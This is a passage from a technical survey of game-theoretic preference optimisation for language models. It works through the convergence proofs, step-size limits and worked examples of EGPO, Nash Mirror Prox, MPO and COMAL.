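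θ_{t+1} − (1−ητ) θ_t − ητ θ* = η P(π̃ − π_τ*)

Now multiply by π̃ − π_τ* and sum over responses. The right side vanishes by the same cancellation as before. The left side rearranges into

KL(π_τ*‖π_{t+1}) = (1−ητ) KL(π_τ*‖π_t) − (1−ητ) KL(π̃‖π_t) − ητ KL(π̃‖π_τ*) + KL(π̃‖π_{t+1})

This holds for any opponent π̃, including EGPO's. Three of the four terms help convergence, provided ητ is at most 1. The last term works against it and measures how poorly π̃ approximates the next policy.

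For the implicit update, the prediction is exact and the last term is zero. Regularised mirror descent uses π_t as the opponent, which is one step behind, so the term is of order η². EGPO's prediction error is much smaller because the trial and the update differ only in the win rates they use, so the term is of order η⁴. In the first iteration of the example, the term is about 0.000015 for EGPO and 0.0011 for mirror descent.

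To bound the term, subtract the update line from the trial line. This gives θ̃ − θ_{t+1} = ηP(π_t − π̃), and so

KL(π̃‖π_{t+1}) + KL(π_{t+1}‖π̃) = η (π̃ − π_{t+1})ᵀ P (π_t − π̃)

The right side is a product of two small differences between policies. Pinsker's inequality says that the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, squared, is at most twice their KL divergence. With it, Zhou and colleagues bound the right side by

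η|Y| [ KL(π_{t+1}‖π̃) + KL(π̃‖π_t) ]

If η is small enough, the left side and the helpful terms of the identity outweigh both of these, which leaves KL(π_τ*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1−ητ) KL(π_τ*‖π_t).

The factor |Y| comes from bounding the preference matrix by its largest possible row sum. The largest single entry would be enough, since the matrix multiplies two differences whose absolute values have bounded sums. Cen and colleagues use the largest entry, and their limit for the predictive update is 1/(τ + 2m), where m is the largest payoff in absolute value. Subtracting 1/2 from every preference doesn't change the policies, so m is 0.3 in the example and the limit is 1.43. Their theorem therefore covers the run at η = 1 and guarantees a 10% reduction per iteration. Using the largest entry also removes |Y| from the step-size limit for EGPO. This matters for language models, where a limit of roughly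 1/(2|Y|) would be effectively zero.

### How large the noise floor is

If a trainer estimates each win rate from n separate 0-or-1 verdicts, the variance proxy is at most 1/(4n). In the three-response game at τ = 0.1, the floor is then about 22/n. With one verdict per response, the floor is about 22, far above the uniform policy's starting divergence of 0.05. Lowering the floor to 0.01 takes about 2,200 verdicts per response for each of the two updates.

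The floor does not depend on η, which is unusual. In most noisy gradient methods a smaller step averages the errors over more iterations and so ends up closer to the solution. This looks like slack in the proof. The noise enters through the product of η, the noise ε and the difference u = π_{t+1} − π̃. Zhou and colleagues bound the product by

(η/2)‖ε‖² + (η/2)‖u‖²

where ‖ε‖ is the largest error and ‖u‖ is the sum of absolute differences. It is equally true that the product is at most

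η²‖ε‖² + ‖u‖²/4

The helpful terms can still absorb the part with u at the theorem's step sizes. Each iteration then adds noise of order η² instead of η, and the floor becomes 8ησ² log(3|Y|)/τ, which shrinks with the step size. Smaller steps need more iterations, so the total number of verdicts may not fall much, but a trainer can collect them in small batches.

### The generalised IPO loss

Online IPO draws two responses from the current policy and has a judge compare them with each other. Each response therefore has two roles: it is one of the pair whose probabilities the loss adjusts, and it is the opponent for the other. Zhou and colleagues separate the roles. Their loss draws the pair (y, y′) from a distribution ρ and measures win rates against an opponent μ:

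L(θ; ρ, μ) = E_{(y,y′)∼ρ} [ ( h(y) − h(y′) − [ P(y ≻ μ) − P(y′ ≻ μ) ]/τ )² ]

As before, h(y) = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ), and the gradient treats ρ and μ as fixed.

For a tabular policy, define d(y) = θ_y − θ_ref,y − P(y ≻ μ)/τ. The loss is then the average of (d(y) − d(y′))² over the pairs. If both members of the pair are uniform over all responses, the derivative with respect to θ_y is

(4/|Y|) [ d(y) − d̄ ]

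where d̄ is the plain average of d. Subtracting ητ|Y|/4 times this gradient changes θ_y by −ητd(y) plus a constant that the softmax ignores. The result is

(1−ητ) θ + ητ θ_ref + η Pμ

This is the EGPO formula. Setting μ = π_t gives the trial step, and setting μ = π̃ gives the update step. Both steps evaluate the gradient at θ_t.

In the first iteration of the example, h is zero for every response. The gradient with μ = π_t is (−0.889, 0.444, 0.444), and the multiplier is 1 × 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.075. The step moves θ to (0.067, −0.033, −0.033), which gives the trial policy (0.356, 0.322, 0.322).

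This equivalence requires sampling pairs uniformly, so that each step moves every response the same fraction of the way to its target. If the pair comes from the current policy, as in online IPO, the derivative is 4π(y)[ d(y) − E_π[d] ]. A response with probability 0.001 then moves 500 times more slowly than one with probability 0.5, even if both are equally far from their targets.

The same loss covers several of the methods in the previous sections:

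| Update | Pair (y, y′) | Opponent μ |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised mirror descent | uniform | current policy π_t |
| Nash-MD | uniform | mixture q_t of π_t and the reference |
| Online IPO | current policy π_t | current policy π_t |
| EGPO, trial | uniform | current policy π_t |
| EGPO, update | uniform | trial policy π̃ |

### Nested and single-step optimisation

Mirror descent and Nash-MD define the next policy as the solution of an optimisation problem. A formula gives the solution for a tabular policy, but a language model has to approach it by gradient descent. Training therefore has two loops. The inner loop runs gradient descent on one problem with the opponent fixed, and the outer loop sets the next problem.

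In practice the inner loop gets only a few gradient steps, so each outer step starts from an approximate solution to the previous one. Zhou and colleagues object that these errors accumulate and that convergence proofs usually leave them out. In the first mirror-descent step of the three-response game, the exact solution raises A's log-probability by 0.1 relative to B and C, but one gradient step on the inner objective with a learning rate of 1 raises it by only 0.033, because the policy gradient has an extra factor of π(y). A learning rate of 3 would correct this at the uniform policy, but not at other policies, where the responses have different probabilities.

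A single gradient step on the uniform IPO loss, with the right multiplier, gives the exact solution of the inner problem, so there is no need for an inner loop. This also works for mirror descent and Nash-MD, so it is a separate contribution from EGPO's look-ahead. Zhou and colleagues implement versions of both older methods this way as baselines.

The equivalence is exact only for tabular policies. In a neural network all responses share parameters, so a step that raises one response's probability also changes the probabilities of responses that were not in the batch. Zhou and colleagues also train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the multiplier ητ|Y|/4 has no direct counterpart in their code. Single-step training does remove one source of error, so their claim that it is more faithful to the theory still seems fair, but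 Theorem 1 does not cover the trained network.

### Estimating the loss from samples

The loss contains exact win rates against μ, which a trainer has to estimate. Zhou and colleagues draw a third response y″ from μ and have the judge compare it with both members of the pair. The target [ P(y ≻ μ) − P(y′ ≻ μ) ]/τ then becomes

[ I(y, y″) − I(y′, y″) ]/τ

where I is 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses, or any other unbiased estimate of the preference. At τ = 0.1 the target for a single sample is −10, 0 or 10. Expanding the square shows that the gradient is still correct on average, because the verdicts enter it only linearly. (The loss itself comes out too high, by an amount that does not depend on θ.) Each sample needs three responses and two verdicts, compared with two responses and one verdict for online IPO.

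The noise in this estimate differs from the noise in Theorem 1, which assumes a noisy win rate for every response at each step. A sampled pair updates only two responses, and the multiplier ητ|Y|/4 compensates for the responses not sampled. With a fixed batch size, the variance of each response's update therefore grows roughly in proportion to |Y|. This variance is manageable in Zhou and colleagues' tabular simulations, which draw 100 samples per update for ten responses. Sampling pairs could not work with separate parameters for every possible text, so a language model has to rely on generalising from the sampled pairs.

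### Approximating uniform pairs

Sampling uniformly from all texts would produce gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues restrict the response space to meaningful answers to the prompt. They approximate uniform sampling by generating from the current policy with top-k 10 and temperature 2. Top-k 10 limits each choice to the ten most probable next tokens. Temperature 2 halves the logits, which reduces the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to its square root, so odds of 100 to 1 become 10 to 1.

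The flattened distribution is flatter than the current policy but still far from uniform over whole responses. The runs generated at most 64 tokens per response. If each token of one 64-token response is twice as probable under the current policy as the corresponding token of another, the first response is 2⁶⁴ times as probable as the second. Under the flattened distribution, ignoring the renormalisation at each token, it is still 2³² times as probable, or about four billion.

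For a tabular policy, the choice of pairs affects the path and speed of training but not the final policy, as long as every response can appear in a pair. The gradient is zero only if d is the same for every response that the pairs cover. Top-k sampling breaks this condition because a response that needs a token outside the top k never appears in a pair. The loss then doesn't constrain that response's probability, which depends on how the network generalises from the responses that do appear.

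### Two updates per iteration

An EGPO iteration takes about twice as much computation as a mirror-descent iteration. The trainer samples pairs, opponents and verdicts for the trial step, then draws new opponents from the trial policy and takes a second gradient step. It also has to keep the weights from before the trial step, since the second step starts from them. Zhou and colleagues used adapters, so they needed a second copy of only the adapter, not the whole model. They list the doubled computation as a limitation and call for designs that need fewer samples.

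Cen and colleagues had already analysed a variant called *optimistic multiplicative weights*. It makes its prediction with the win rates from the previous iteration's trial policy, so each iteration needs only one new set of win rates instead of two. They prove the same linear rate, 1 − ητ per iteration, but the maximum step size is roughly half as large, so the method could need enough extra iterations to offset the fewer evaluations in each one. In their simulations of random games with 100 actions per player, both methods used a step size of 0.1 and their convergence curves almost coincided, so the optimistic version got about the same result with half as many payoff evaluations.

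## Nash Mirror Prox: look-ahead steps and a slow-moving target

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues proposed a method with the same look-ahead in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox* in May 2025, two months after EGPO. They proved that it converges at a linear rate that does not depend on the number of responses. They later renamed the paper *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* and replaced the look-ahead with a second anchor, a slowly updated copy of the model. The neural-network version of the method had used this copy from the start.

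### The proximal-point step

The proximal-point method, which Martinet introduced in 1970, replaces one hard game with a series of easier ones. Each round adds a second KL payment, for moving away from the last policy π_k. The next policy is the equilibrium of this modified game, so it is a best response to itself:

π_{k+1} = argmax_π [ P(π ≻ π_{k+1}) − τ KL(π‖π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_k) ]

The two KL penalties act like a single penalty of strength τ + 1/η that pulls the policy toward a geometric mixture of π_ref and π_k, in which π_k has weight 1/(1+ητ). Each round is therefore an ordinary regularised game with stronger regularisation, which makes it easier to solve. In the three-response game at τ = 0.1, any η below 10 raises the strength above 0.2, where Koriyama and Liang's condition guarantees that alternating best responses converge.

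The extra penalty doesn't change where the method converges. Once the policy stops changing, its distance from the previous policy is zero, so only the penalty for distance from the reference policy remains. With exact steps, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium falls by a factor of at least 1 + ητ each round, however large η is. But a large η makes each round nearly as hard to solve as the original game.

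### Two best responses

Arkadi Nemirovski's Mirror Prox (2004) extends Korpelevich's extragradient method to other measures of distance, including the KL divergence. Nash Mirror Prox applies it to the preference game by taking only the first two best responses in each proximal round:

- trial: π̃ = argmax_π [ P(π ≻ π_k) − τ KL(π‖π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_k) ]
- update: π_{k+1} = argmax_π [ P(π ≻ π̃) − τ KL(π‖π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_k) ]

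Both steps stay close to the same π_k and differ only in the opponent. The update has the closed form

log π_{k+1}(y) = [ log π_k(y) + ητ log π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ π̃) ] / (1+ητ) + constant

and the trial step has the same form with π_k as the opponent. (Tiapkin and colleagues' learning rate equals ητ here, so their preferred value, twice the regularisation strength, is η = 2.)

In the three-response game with τ = 0.1, η = 2 and a uniform start, the trial policy is (0.371, 0.314, 0.314). Responses A, B and C win 56.3%, 45.1% and 47.4% of comparisons against it, and the update gives (0.371, 0.308, 0.320). The divergence from the regularised equilibrium falls from 0.0495 to 0.0322.

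EGPO replaces the penalty τ KL(π‖π_ref) with a linear approximation at the current policy, while Nash Mirror Prox keeps it exact. For a tabular policy, the two methods differ only in step size. Their closed forms show that Nash Mirror Prox with step size η produces exactly the same policies as EGPO with step size η/(1+ητ), so the run above is equivalent to EGPO with a step size of 1.67. Tiapkin and colleagues instead describe the difference as one of geometry, because EGPO updates softmax parameters and Nash Mirror Prox updates the policy itself. Keeping the penalty exact guarantees a positive weight on the old policy, whereas EGPO's weight, 1 − ητ, becomes negative when η exceeds 1/τ.

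### Why the number of responses drops out

For τ ≤ 1/2, η ≤ 2 and training that starts at the reference policy, the convergence theorem gives

KL(π_τ*‖π_K) ≤ (1/(2τ)) (1+ητ)^(−K)

At τ = 0.1 and η = 2, this guarantees a divergence below 0.01 after 35 iterations, or 70 rounds of win rates. Nash-MD needed about 80,000 steps for the corresponding guarantee.

The proof uses a property of the two maximisations. Each objective is a win rate minus KL payments, so any policy π falls short of the maximum by exactly τ + 1/η times the KL divergence from π to the maximiser. Apply this to the update with π = π_τ*, and to the trial step with π = π_{k+1}. Adding the two equations and multiplying by η gives

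(1+ητ) KL(π_τ*‖π_{k+1}) = KL(π_τ*‖π_k) − η [ P_τ(π_τ* ≻ π̃) − 1/2 ] − KL(π̃‖π_k) − (1+ητ) KL(π_{k+1}‖π̃) + η (π_{k+1} − π̃)ᵀ P (π̃ − π_k)

As in the earlier proofs, the bracket is never negative, so only the last term can slow convergence. Both differences in it sum to zero, so subtracting 1/2 from every preference changes nothing, and the remaining entries are at most 1/2 in size. The term is therefore at most η/2 times the product of the two sums of absolute differences. By Pinsker's inequality, this is at most

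(η/2) [ KL(π_{k+1}‖π̃) + KL(π̃‖π_k) ]

When η ≤ 2, the two negative KL terms cancel it, leaving KL(π_τ*‖π_{k+1}) ≤ KL(π_τ*‖π_k)/(1+ητ). The starting divergence is at most 1/(2τ), as shown for Nash-MD.

The bound on the last term uses the largest entry of the preference matrix, as Cen and colleagues' proof does, instead of the row sum that Zhou and colleagues use, so the number of responses |Y| never appears. Tiapkin and colleagues' poster lists a rate for EGPO that includes |Y| and a rate for their own method that doesn't, but the two methods take the same steps, so the difference comes from the proofs. If preferences can take any value from 0 to 1, Cen and colleagues' theorem covers step sizes up to η = 1 in the notation of Nash Mirror Prox, so the new limit is twice as large.

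### Rare responses and exploitability

Even when the KL divergence is small, the trained policy's probabilities for rare responses can be off by a large factor. If the equilibrium gives a response probability 10⁻⁹ and the trained policy gives it 10⁻⁶, that response is a thousand times too likely but adds only about 10⁻⁶ to KL(π_τ*‖π). Tiapkin and colleagues therefore also bound the error in log-probabilities, measured by s_k, which is half the gap between the largest and smallest values of log π_k(y) − log π_τ*(y). If s_k is 0.01, the ratio of any two responses' probabilities is within about 2% of its equilibrium value.

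The equilibrium satisfies the same closed form with π_τ* in place of π_k, π̃ and π_{k+1}. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

(1+ητ) s_{k+1} ≤ s_k + (η/2) Σ_y |π̃(y) − π_τ*(y)|

By Pinsker's inequality, the last sum is at most a multiple of the square root of a KL divergence, so s_K shrinks like (1+ητ)^(−K/2). The exponent is half that of the divergence, but this does not weaken the result, because near the equilibrium the divergence is proportional to the square of the log-probability error.

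The regularised exploitability bound has the same halved exponent and applies to the trial policy π̃. Its loss against π_τ* is the bracket in the proof, which is at most KL(π_τ*‖π_k)/η. A rival μ other than π_τ* can gain at most an extra

(1/2) Σ_y |π̃(y) − π_τ*(y)| · Σ_y |μ(y) − π_τ*(y)|

If we know only that the sum for μ is at most 2, the product shrinks only as fast as the first sum, which is like the square root of the divergence. But the strongest rival is the best response to π̃, which approaches π_τ* as π̃ does. Its sum is at most 1/τ times the sum for π̃, so the product shrinks in proportion to the divergence itself, with an extra factor of 1/τ in the constant.

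### Solving each step approximately

Neither maximisation can be computed exactly for a language model, so an inner loop of policy-gradient steps has to approximate it. The approximation can reach a nearly optimal objective value and still not be accurate enough. Suppose the exact step assigns probability 0.001 to a response and the approximation assigns it almost zero. At τ = 0.1 and η = 2, the objective falls by only about 0.0006, but KL(π_τ*‖π) can become arbitrarily large. The next step starts from this policy and multiplies its probabilities, so the response's probability may take many iterations to recover.

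Tiapkin and colleagues instead require each approximate policy to match the log-probabilities of the exact one to within ε̄. Following these errors through the proof shows that the trial and update steps together add at most 3ε̄ to the divergence per iteration. Earlier errors shrink by a factor of 1 + ητ each iteration, so the total stays below 3ε̄(1+ητ)/(ητ), which is 18ε̄ at τ = 0.1 and η = 2. Keeping this bound below 0.01 requires ε̄ of about 0.0006.

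For a tabular policy, Tiapkin and colleagues show that, with high probability, every inner problem reaches this accuracy after a number of gradient steps of order

(1/c) log( 1/(τε̄) )

with a batch size of order 1/(cε̄)², up to logarithmic factors. The constant c is the problem. For a single inner problem, it is the smallest probability that the exact solution gives any response, multiplied by exp(−2s), where s is the starting log-probability error. It reflects how slowly a policy gradient moves rare responses.

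In the first trial step of the example, c is about 0.27, and about 26 exact gradient steps reduce the error to a thousandth. Sampling noise is a bigger obstacle. With one verdict per sample, the batch-size formula gives more than a billion samples per gradient step for an accuracy of only 0.01. If some response has probability 50,000^(−200), as a 200-token text can, the bound on the number of gradient steps has more than 900 digits. The approximate version of the main theorem depends heavily on the probability of the rarest response, although the main theorem itself does not depend on the number of responses or how rare they are.

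### The revised guarantees

In the revised paper, Tiapkin and colleagues begin by asking when ordinary policy-gradient self-play converges for a policy with general parameters, such as a network. Their version matches online IPO on every sampled pair, not only on average, apart from a constant factor and the clipping of large values.

The main assumption is a *Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality*: the squared length of the gradient is at least 2m times the regularised exploitability, up to an error term for what the network cannot represent. Training then cannot stall at a bad policy, even though the objective is not convex. With exact gradients, convergence is linear when τm ≥ G², where G bounds how fast the policy changes with its parameters.

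This condition on τ arises because exploitability compares the policy with its strongest opponent, and that opponent changes whenever the policy does. These changes also add noise, so the proof needs batches that grow in proportion to the number of steps. The paper leaves open whether small τ really makes self-play unstable or whether the proof is too weak. In its experiments with small networks, exploitability did rise and fall during training when τ was small.

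Proximal rounds avoid the condition. Each round has strength τ + 1/η, so a small enough η makes it strong enough for self-play to converge, whatever τ is. The outer loop then moves the anchor π_k to the result. To check how well a round has been solved, compute for each response

P(π_{k+1} ≻ y) + τ log( π_{k+1}(y)/π_ref(y) ) + (1/η) log( π_{k+1}(y)/π_k(y) )

At the exact solution this is the same for every response. If half its range, squared, is at most ε in every round, then

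KL(π_τ*‖π_k) ≤ (1+ητ/2)^(−k) KL(π_τ*‖π_ref) + 2ε/τ²

The second term is hard to keep low at the small values of τ used in practice. Keeping it below 0.01 requires a half-range below 0.007 at τ = 0.1 and below 0.000007 at τ = 0.0001, the value in the first version's language-model runs. Measuring even one win rate that precisely would take about five billion verdicts.

Reaching regularised exploitability ε with a tabular policy and a single prompt takes on the order of 1/ε gradient steps and 1/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. With many prompts and a more general class of policies, these become 1/ε² and 1/ε⁴. The guarantee no longer requires a minimum τ, but its constants can still depend on the probabilities of the reference policy's least likely responses.

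### One gradient step and a moving target

The neural-network version drops the inner loop and the trial policy. It keeps three models: the current model π_θ, the fixed reference, and a *target* that takes the place of π_k. For each prompt, the trainer samples two responses from the current model, has the preference model compare them, and takes one gradient step in the direction

[ ∇ log π_θ(y) − ∇ log π_θ(y′) ] · [ P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τΔ_ref − (1/η)Δ_target ]

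Here Δ_ref is log( π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) ) minus the same quantity for y′, and Δ_target is defined the same way, with the target model in place of π_ref. Apart from the target term, this is online IPO's contrastive update.

The first version of the paper used this contrast only for the preference term and gave each response its own KL penalties. Both versions have the same expected direction, because the partner's penalty is only a baseline that cancels what the two penalties share. The revised version can also be written as the online IPO loss with strength τ + 1/η and the geometric mixture from the proximal round as the reference.

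Since the opponent is now the current model, the practical algorithm is self-play inside a proximal round rather than Mirror Prox. The revised paper's new name, Nash Prox, fits it better.

After each gradient step, the target's weights move a fraction κ of the way to the current model's:

θ_target ← (1−κ) θ_target + κθ

Nash-EMA-PG also averages weights, but it uses the averaged model as the opponent, while Nash Mirror Prox uses it only as an anchor. Here κ is the share of the new weights, whereas in Nash-EMA-PG it is the share of the old weights. For a tabular policy, averaging parameters means averaging log-probabilities, so the target is a geometric mixture of past policies. This is only approximately true for a neural network.

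### Choosing the averaging rate

A target with rate κ takes about 1/κ steps to catch up with the current model, so 1/κ corresponds to the number of gradient steps per proximal round. At κ = 1, the target equals the current model before each step, so its KL penalty has no gradient and the method is plain self-play. At κ = 0, the target stays at the initial model. If the initial model is also the reference, training moves towards the equilibrium at strength τ + 1/η instead of τ. For any κ in between, the method can stop only where the target and the current model agree. For a tabular policy, that point is the regularised equilibrium at τ, without the shift that a mixed opponent causes in Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD.

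A slow target can speed up training when τ is small. An example is the three-response game at τ = 0.01, with tabular mirror-descent steps in place of the policy gradient because they are easier to analyse. Near the equilibrium, the divergence falls by at most 1% a step without a target, but by about 9% with a target that uses 1/η = 0.1 and κ = 0.1. The faster rate requires an inner step size of 5, which would be unstable without the target. Each step still needs only one set of win rates.

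Tiapkin and colleagues tested κ values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 on random games with 100 responses, using a small network at τ = 0.01 and η = 2. They trained for 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 steps, and the best κ was smaller for longer runs. With κ = 0.001, a proximal round takes about 1,000 steps, so the shortest run completes only about one. The longest completes about 50 and solves each more accurately than it would with a larger κ.

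To avoid choosing a value of κ for each run length, they also decrease it during training as 1/(ct+1), where t counts gradient steps. Rounds then lengthen in proportion to the number of steps already taken, and T steps complete roughly (1/c) log(1+cT) rounds. With c = 0.1, that is about 46 rounds in 1,000 steps and 85 in 50,000.

The first language-model runs, on Gemma-2-2B, used τ = 0.0001, κ = 0.1 and a learning rate ητ of 0.1. In the notation here, η was 1,000, while the Mirror Prox theorem allows at most 2. The target's pull, 1/η, was therefore only 0.001, though this was still ten times the reference's. The model trained with the target won 53.8% of comparisons against one trained without it. The model trained without the target also used a τ ten times as large, so the target may not account for the whole difference.

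## Reaching the equilibrium of the unregularised game

So far, the methods with last-iterate guarantees all converge to the regularised equilibrium. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) points out that this equilibrium may lack *robust alignment*, the paper's term for winning at least 50% of comparisons against every rival. There are three ways to recover this property: make τ very small, keep τ as it is but move the reference policy, or drop the KL penalty and stabilise the updates by prediction.

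### How large the bias is

Averaging the fixed-point equation over the regularised equilibrium π_τ* removes its unknown constant and leaves

P(y ≻ π_τ*) − 1/2 = τ [ log( π_τ*(y)/π_ref(y) ) − KL(π_τ*‖π_ref) ]

The responses that beat the policy are therefore those whose probabilities have risen most in training. Their probabilities would rise further without the pull toward the reference. In the three-response game at τ = 0.1, A's probability has risen most, by a factor of 1.31, and A beats the policy 52.2% of the time. At τ = 0.01, C's probability has risen most, and C beats the policy 50.3% of the time.

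Since no probability exceeds 1, the formula also gives a bound:

P(y ≻ π_τ*) − 1/2 ≤ τ log( 1/π_ref(y) )

A rival whose answers are likely under the reference policy can win only slightly more than half the time, but one whose answers are very unlikely under that policy may win by much more. The bias disappears at a fixed τ only if the reference policy is already an equilibrium of the original game.

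### Making τ small

With a uniform reference policy over |Y| responses, the bound is τ log|Y|. Zhou and colleagues use this to extend EGPO's guarantee to the original game, setting τ = ε/(4 log|Y|) to reach a duality gap of ε. The regularised equilibrium then has a gap of at most ε/2, which leaves ε/2 for the distance between the trained policy and that equilibrium. EGPO's error is multiplied by 1 − ητ at each iteration, so the number of iterations grows as 1/τ, or 1/ε up to logarithmic factors. It also grows with |Y|, because their theorem requires step sizes below about 1/(2|Y|).

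The Nash Mirror Prox theorem gives the same 1/ε dependence without the limit on the step size, so the bound depends on |Y| only logarithmically. For three responses and an exploitability of 0.01 (a duality gap of 0.02), τ has to be about 0.0046. At η = 2, about 1,100 iterations are then enough, each with two rounds of win rates, compared with a bound of 5,500 steps for averaged mirror descent. At an exploitability of 0.001, the bounds are about 16,000 iterations for Nash Mirror Prox and 550,000 steps for averaged mirror descent.

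For texts of 200 tokens, log|Y| is about 2,160, so an exploitability of 0.01 would require τ of about 0.000002. With a trained model as the reference, τ log( 1/π_ref(y) ) replaces τ log|Y| and is smaller for any plausible answer. If the strongest rival gives the 200-token answer from the earlier mirror-descent example, the logarithm is again 139. At τ = 0.0001, the value in the first language-model runs of Nash Mirror Prox, that rival could win at most 51.4% against the exact regularised equilibrium. Those runs therefore had little regularisation bias to remove, but this does not show how close they came to the equilibrium.

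### Resetting the reference

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) leaves τ at a moderate value. Its method, MPO, solves a regularised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and solves the game again. Within each round, it repeats the trial step of Nash Mirror Prox, without the update that follows. This step comes from magnetic mirror descent (Sokota and colleagues, 2022), and the "magnet" here is the reference policy. If η ≤ τ/L², where L is the largest margin |P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2|, each step shrinks the divergence from the regularised equilibrium by a factor of at least 1 + ητ.

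That limit makes a moderate τ useful here. L can be as large as 1/2, so the guaranteed reduction is about 4τ² per step, which is 4% at τ = 0.1 but only 0.04% at τ = 0.01. Without a look-ahead step, a small τ would therefore take many more steps, but resets allow τ to stay at 0.1.

COMAL, which Liu and colleagues circulated in the same month as the first version of MPO, has the same outer loop. Its inner solver is regularised mirror descent, which they carry out with a loss called INPO (iterative Nash policy optimisation). For a winner y_w and a loser y_l sampled from the current policy π_k, the loss is

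[ log( π(y_w)/π(y_l) ) − ητ log( π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ) − (1−ητ) log( π_k(y_w)/π_k(y_l) ) − η/2 ]²

This is the IPO loss at strength 1/η, with the geometric mixture of π_k and π_ref as the reference. Both papers note that any method with last-iterate convergence in the regularised game, including Nash-MD, could be used here.

### Why the resets converge

Let π_n be the reference in round n. The solution of that round's game is a best response to itself, so

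π_{n+1}(y) ∝ π_n(y) exp( P(y ≻ π_{n+1})/τ )

This is a proximal-point step on the original game, with 1/τ as the step size. The KL term now penalises moving away from the last solution rather than from the starting policy.

Now take logarithms, average once over an equilibrium π* of the original game and once over π_{n+1}, and subtract. The normalising constant cancels:

KL(π*‖π_{n+1}) = KL(π*‖π_n) − KL(π_{n+1}‖π_n) − [ P(π* ≻ π_{n+1}) − 1/2 ]/τ

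The bracket is never negative because π* wins at least half the time. Each round therefore brings the policy closer to π* by at least the divergence between the new policy and the old one. These divergences add up to at most the starting distance KL(π*‖π_1), so they go to zero and the policy eventually stops moving. If all responses keep positive probability, it can only stop where all win rates are equal, which is an equilibrium.

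For the three-response game at τ = 0.1 with a uniform start, the exact rounds are:

| Round | Policy (A, B, C) | KL from (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) | Strongest rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.0872 | 56.7% (A) |
| 1 | (0.437, 0.196, 0.366) | 0.0377 | 52.2% (A) |
| 2 | (0.428, 0.133, 0.439) | 0.0194 | 51.6% (C) |
| 3 | (0.374, 0.120, 0.506) | 0.0103 | 51.3% (C) |

Near the equilibrium, every further round halves the divergence. A smaller τ makes each round more productive but also harder to solve.

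Liu and colleagues prove that COMAL's policies converge to an equilibrium if some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response that the initial model can write. They don't give a convergence rate. The theorem also holds when each round is solved approximately, provided that the error in round t is below a constant times 1/t⁴. This constant can be tiny because it depends exponentially on the inverse of the equilibrium's smallest probability. In the three-response game, the theorem requires a KL error below 10⁻³⁰ in the first round. Mirror descent converges linearly, so with η = 1 and exact win rates it reaches that accuracy in about 340 steps. Sampled comparisons can't achieve that accuracy.

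Wang and colleagues' convergence result is also asymptotic, and for resets at fixed intervals their proof lets the length of each round go to infinity. Zhou and colleagues accordingly list MPO's convergence to the original equilibrium as asymptotic, but Chen and colleagues say it reaches a duality gap of ε after about 1/ε² steps. That rate probably comes from a theorem in MPO's appendix that bounds the gap by a multiple of 1/√N. However, the theorem assumes a distance measure with bounded curvature, and the curvature of the KL divergence grows without bound as probabilities approach zero.

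### Resets in practice

MPO's practical algorithm uses a different opponent from its theory. To save memory, Wang and colleagues keep a single extra model as both reference and opponent, and replace it only at the end of a round. A round that runs to completion then gives the best response to the old policy, which amounts to plain mirror descent with step size 1/τ. In the three-response game at τ = 0.1, such a round doubles the divergence near the equilibrium, whereas an exact round would halve it. Their language-model runs had only three or four rounds, probably too few for a spiral to show.

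In an ablation, training with a moving reference clearly outperformed training with a fixed one. This fits the theory, but resetting the reference also lets the model move further from its starting point, which alone could explain the gain when preferences are close to transitive.

Liu and colleagues ran a more direct check on a synthetic game with three responses, a, b and c. In this game, b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time and a beats c 80% of the time, so the only equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). They started every method at (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and gave COMAL 200 rounds of 25 steps, with τ = 0.1 and η = 0.3.

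Mirror descent, iterative IPO and SPPO cycled around the equilibrium without converging. Iterative DPO jumped between policies that gave almost all their probability to one response, because the response that wins one round loses to the next round's winner. INPO on its own converged to the equilibrium of the regularised game, not the original one. With the starting policy as the reference, that equilibrium is about (0.275, 0.280, 0.445), and a policy that always answers c wins 52.9% of comparisons against it. Only COMAL reached the original game's equilibrium, (4/11, 3/11, 4/11).

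The test did not include any look-ahead or optimistic method, so it does not show that resets are the only way to reach the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues describe how to implement Mirror Prox and optimistic multiplicative weights for language models, but leave testing them to future work.

### Predicting the next win rates

Optimistic multiplicative weights, the single-evaluation variant of EGPO's look-ahead, can also run without the KL penalty. Its two steps are then:

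- trial: π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π̃_{t−1}) )
- update: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π̃_t) )

Eliminating π_t gives a rule for the trial policies alone:

log π̃_{t+1}(y) = log π̃_t(y) + 2η P(y ≻ π̃_t) − η P(y ≻ π̃_{t−1}) + constant

The last two win-rate terms equal η times the latest win rate plus η times its most recent change. The method therefore assumes that the next change will be like the last one. (Chen and colleagues' formal definition has a minimum where a maximum belongs, and read literally it would promote the losing responses. The version they implemented has the right signs.)

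In the three-response game with η = 1 and a uniform start, the first iteration is the same as EGPO's and gives (0.356, 0.320, 0.324). The second trial step reuses the latest win rates instead of computing new ones. The second update then gives (0.379, 0.304, 0.317). The divergence from the equilibrium falls from 0.0872 to 0.0861 and then to 0.0849, whereas plain mirror descent increased it at the first step. Near the equilibrium, the divergence shrinks by about 1% a step, as it does when the look-ahead uses newly computed win rates. At η = 5, it halves every step.

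Two other methods for language models use the same kind of prediction. ONPO (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a duality gap of ε in about 1/ε steps, while SPPO needs about 1/ε². Chen and colleagues note that this guarantee covers only the average policy and that each step requires an inner optimisation. OMPO (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025) applies optimistic updates to multi-turn conversations, and the number of policy updates it needs also grows like 1/ε.

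### The linear rate

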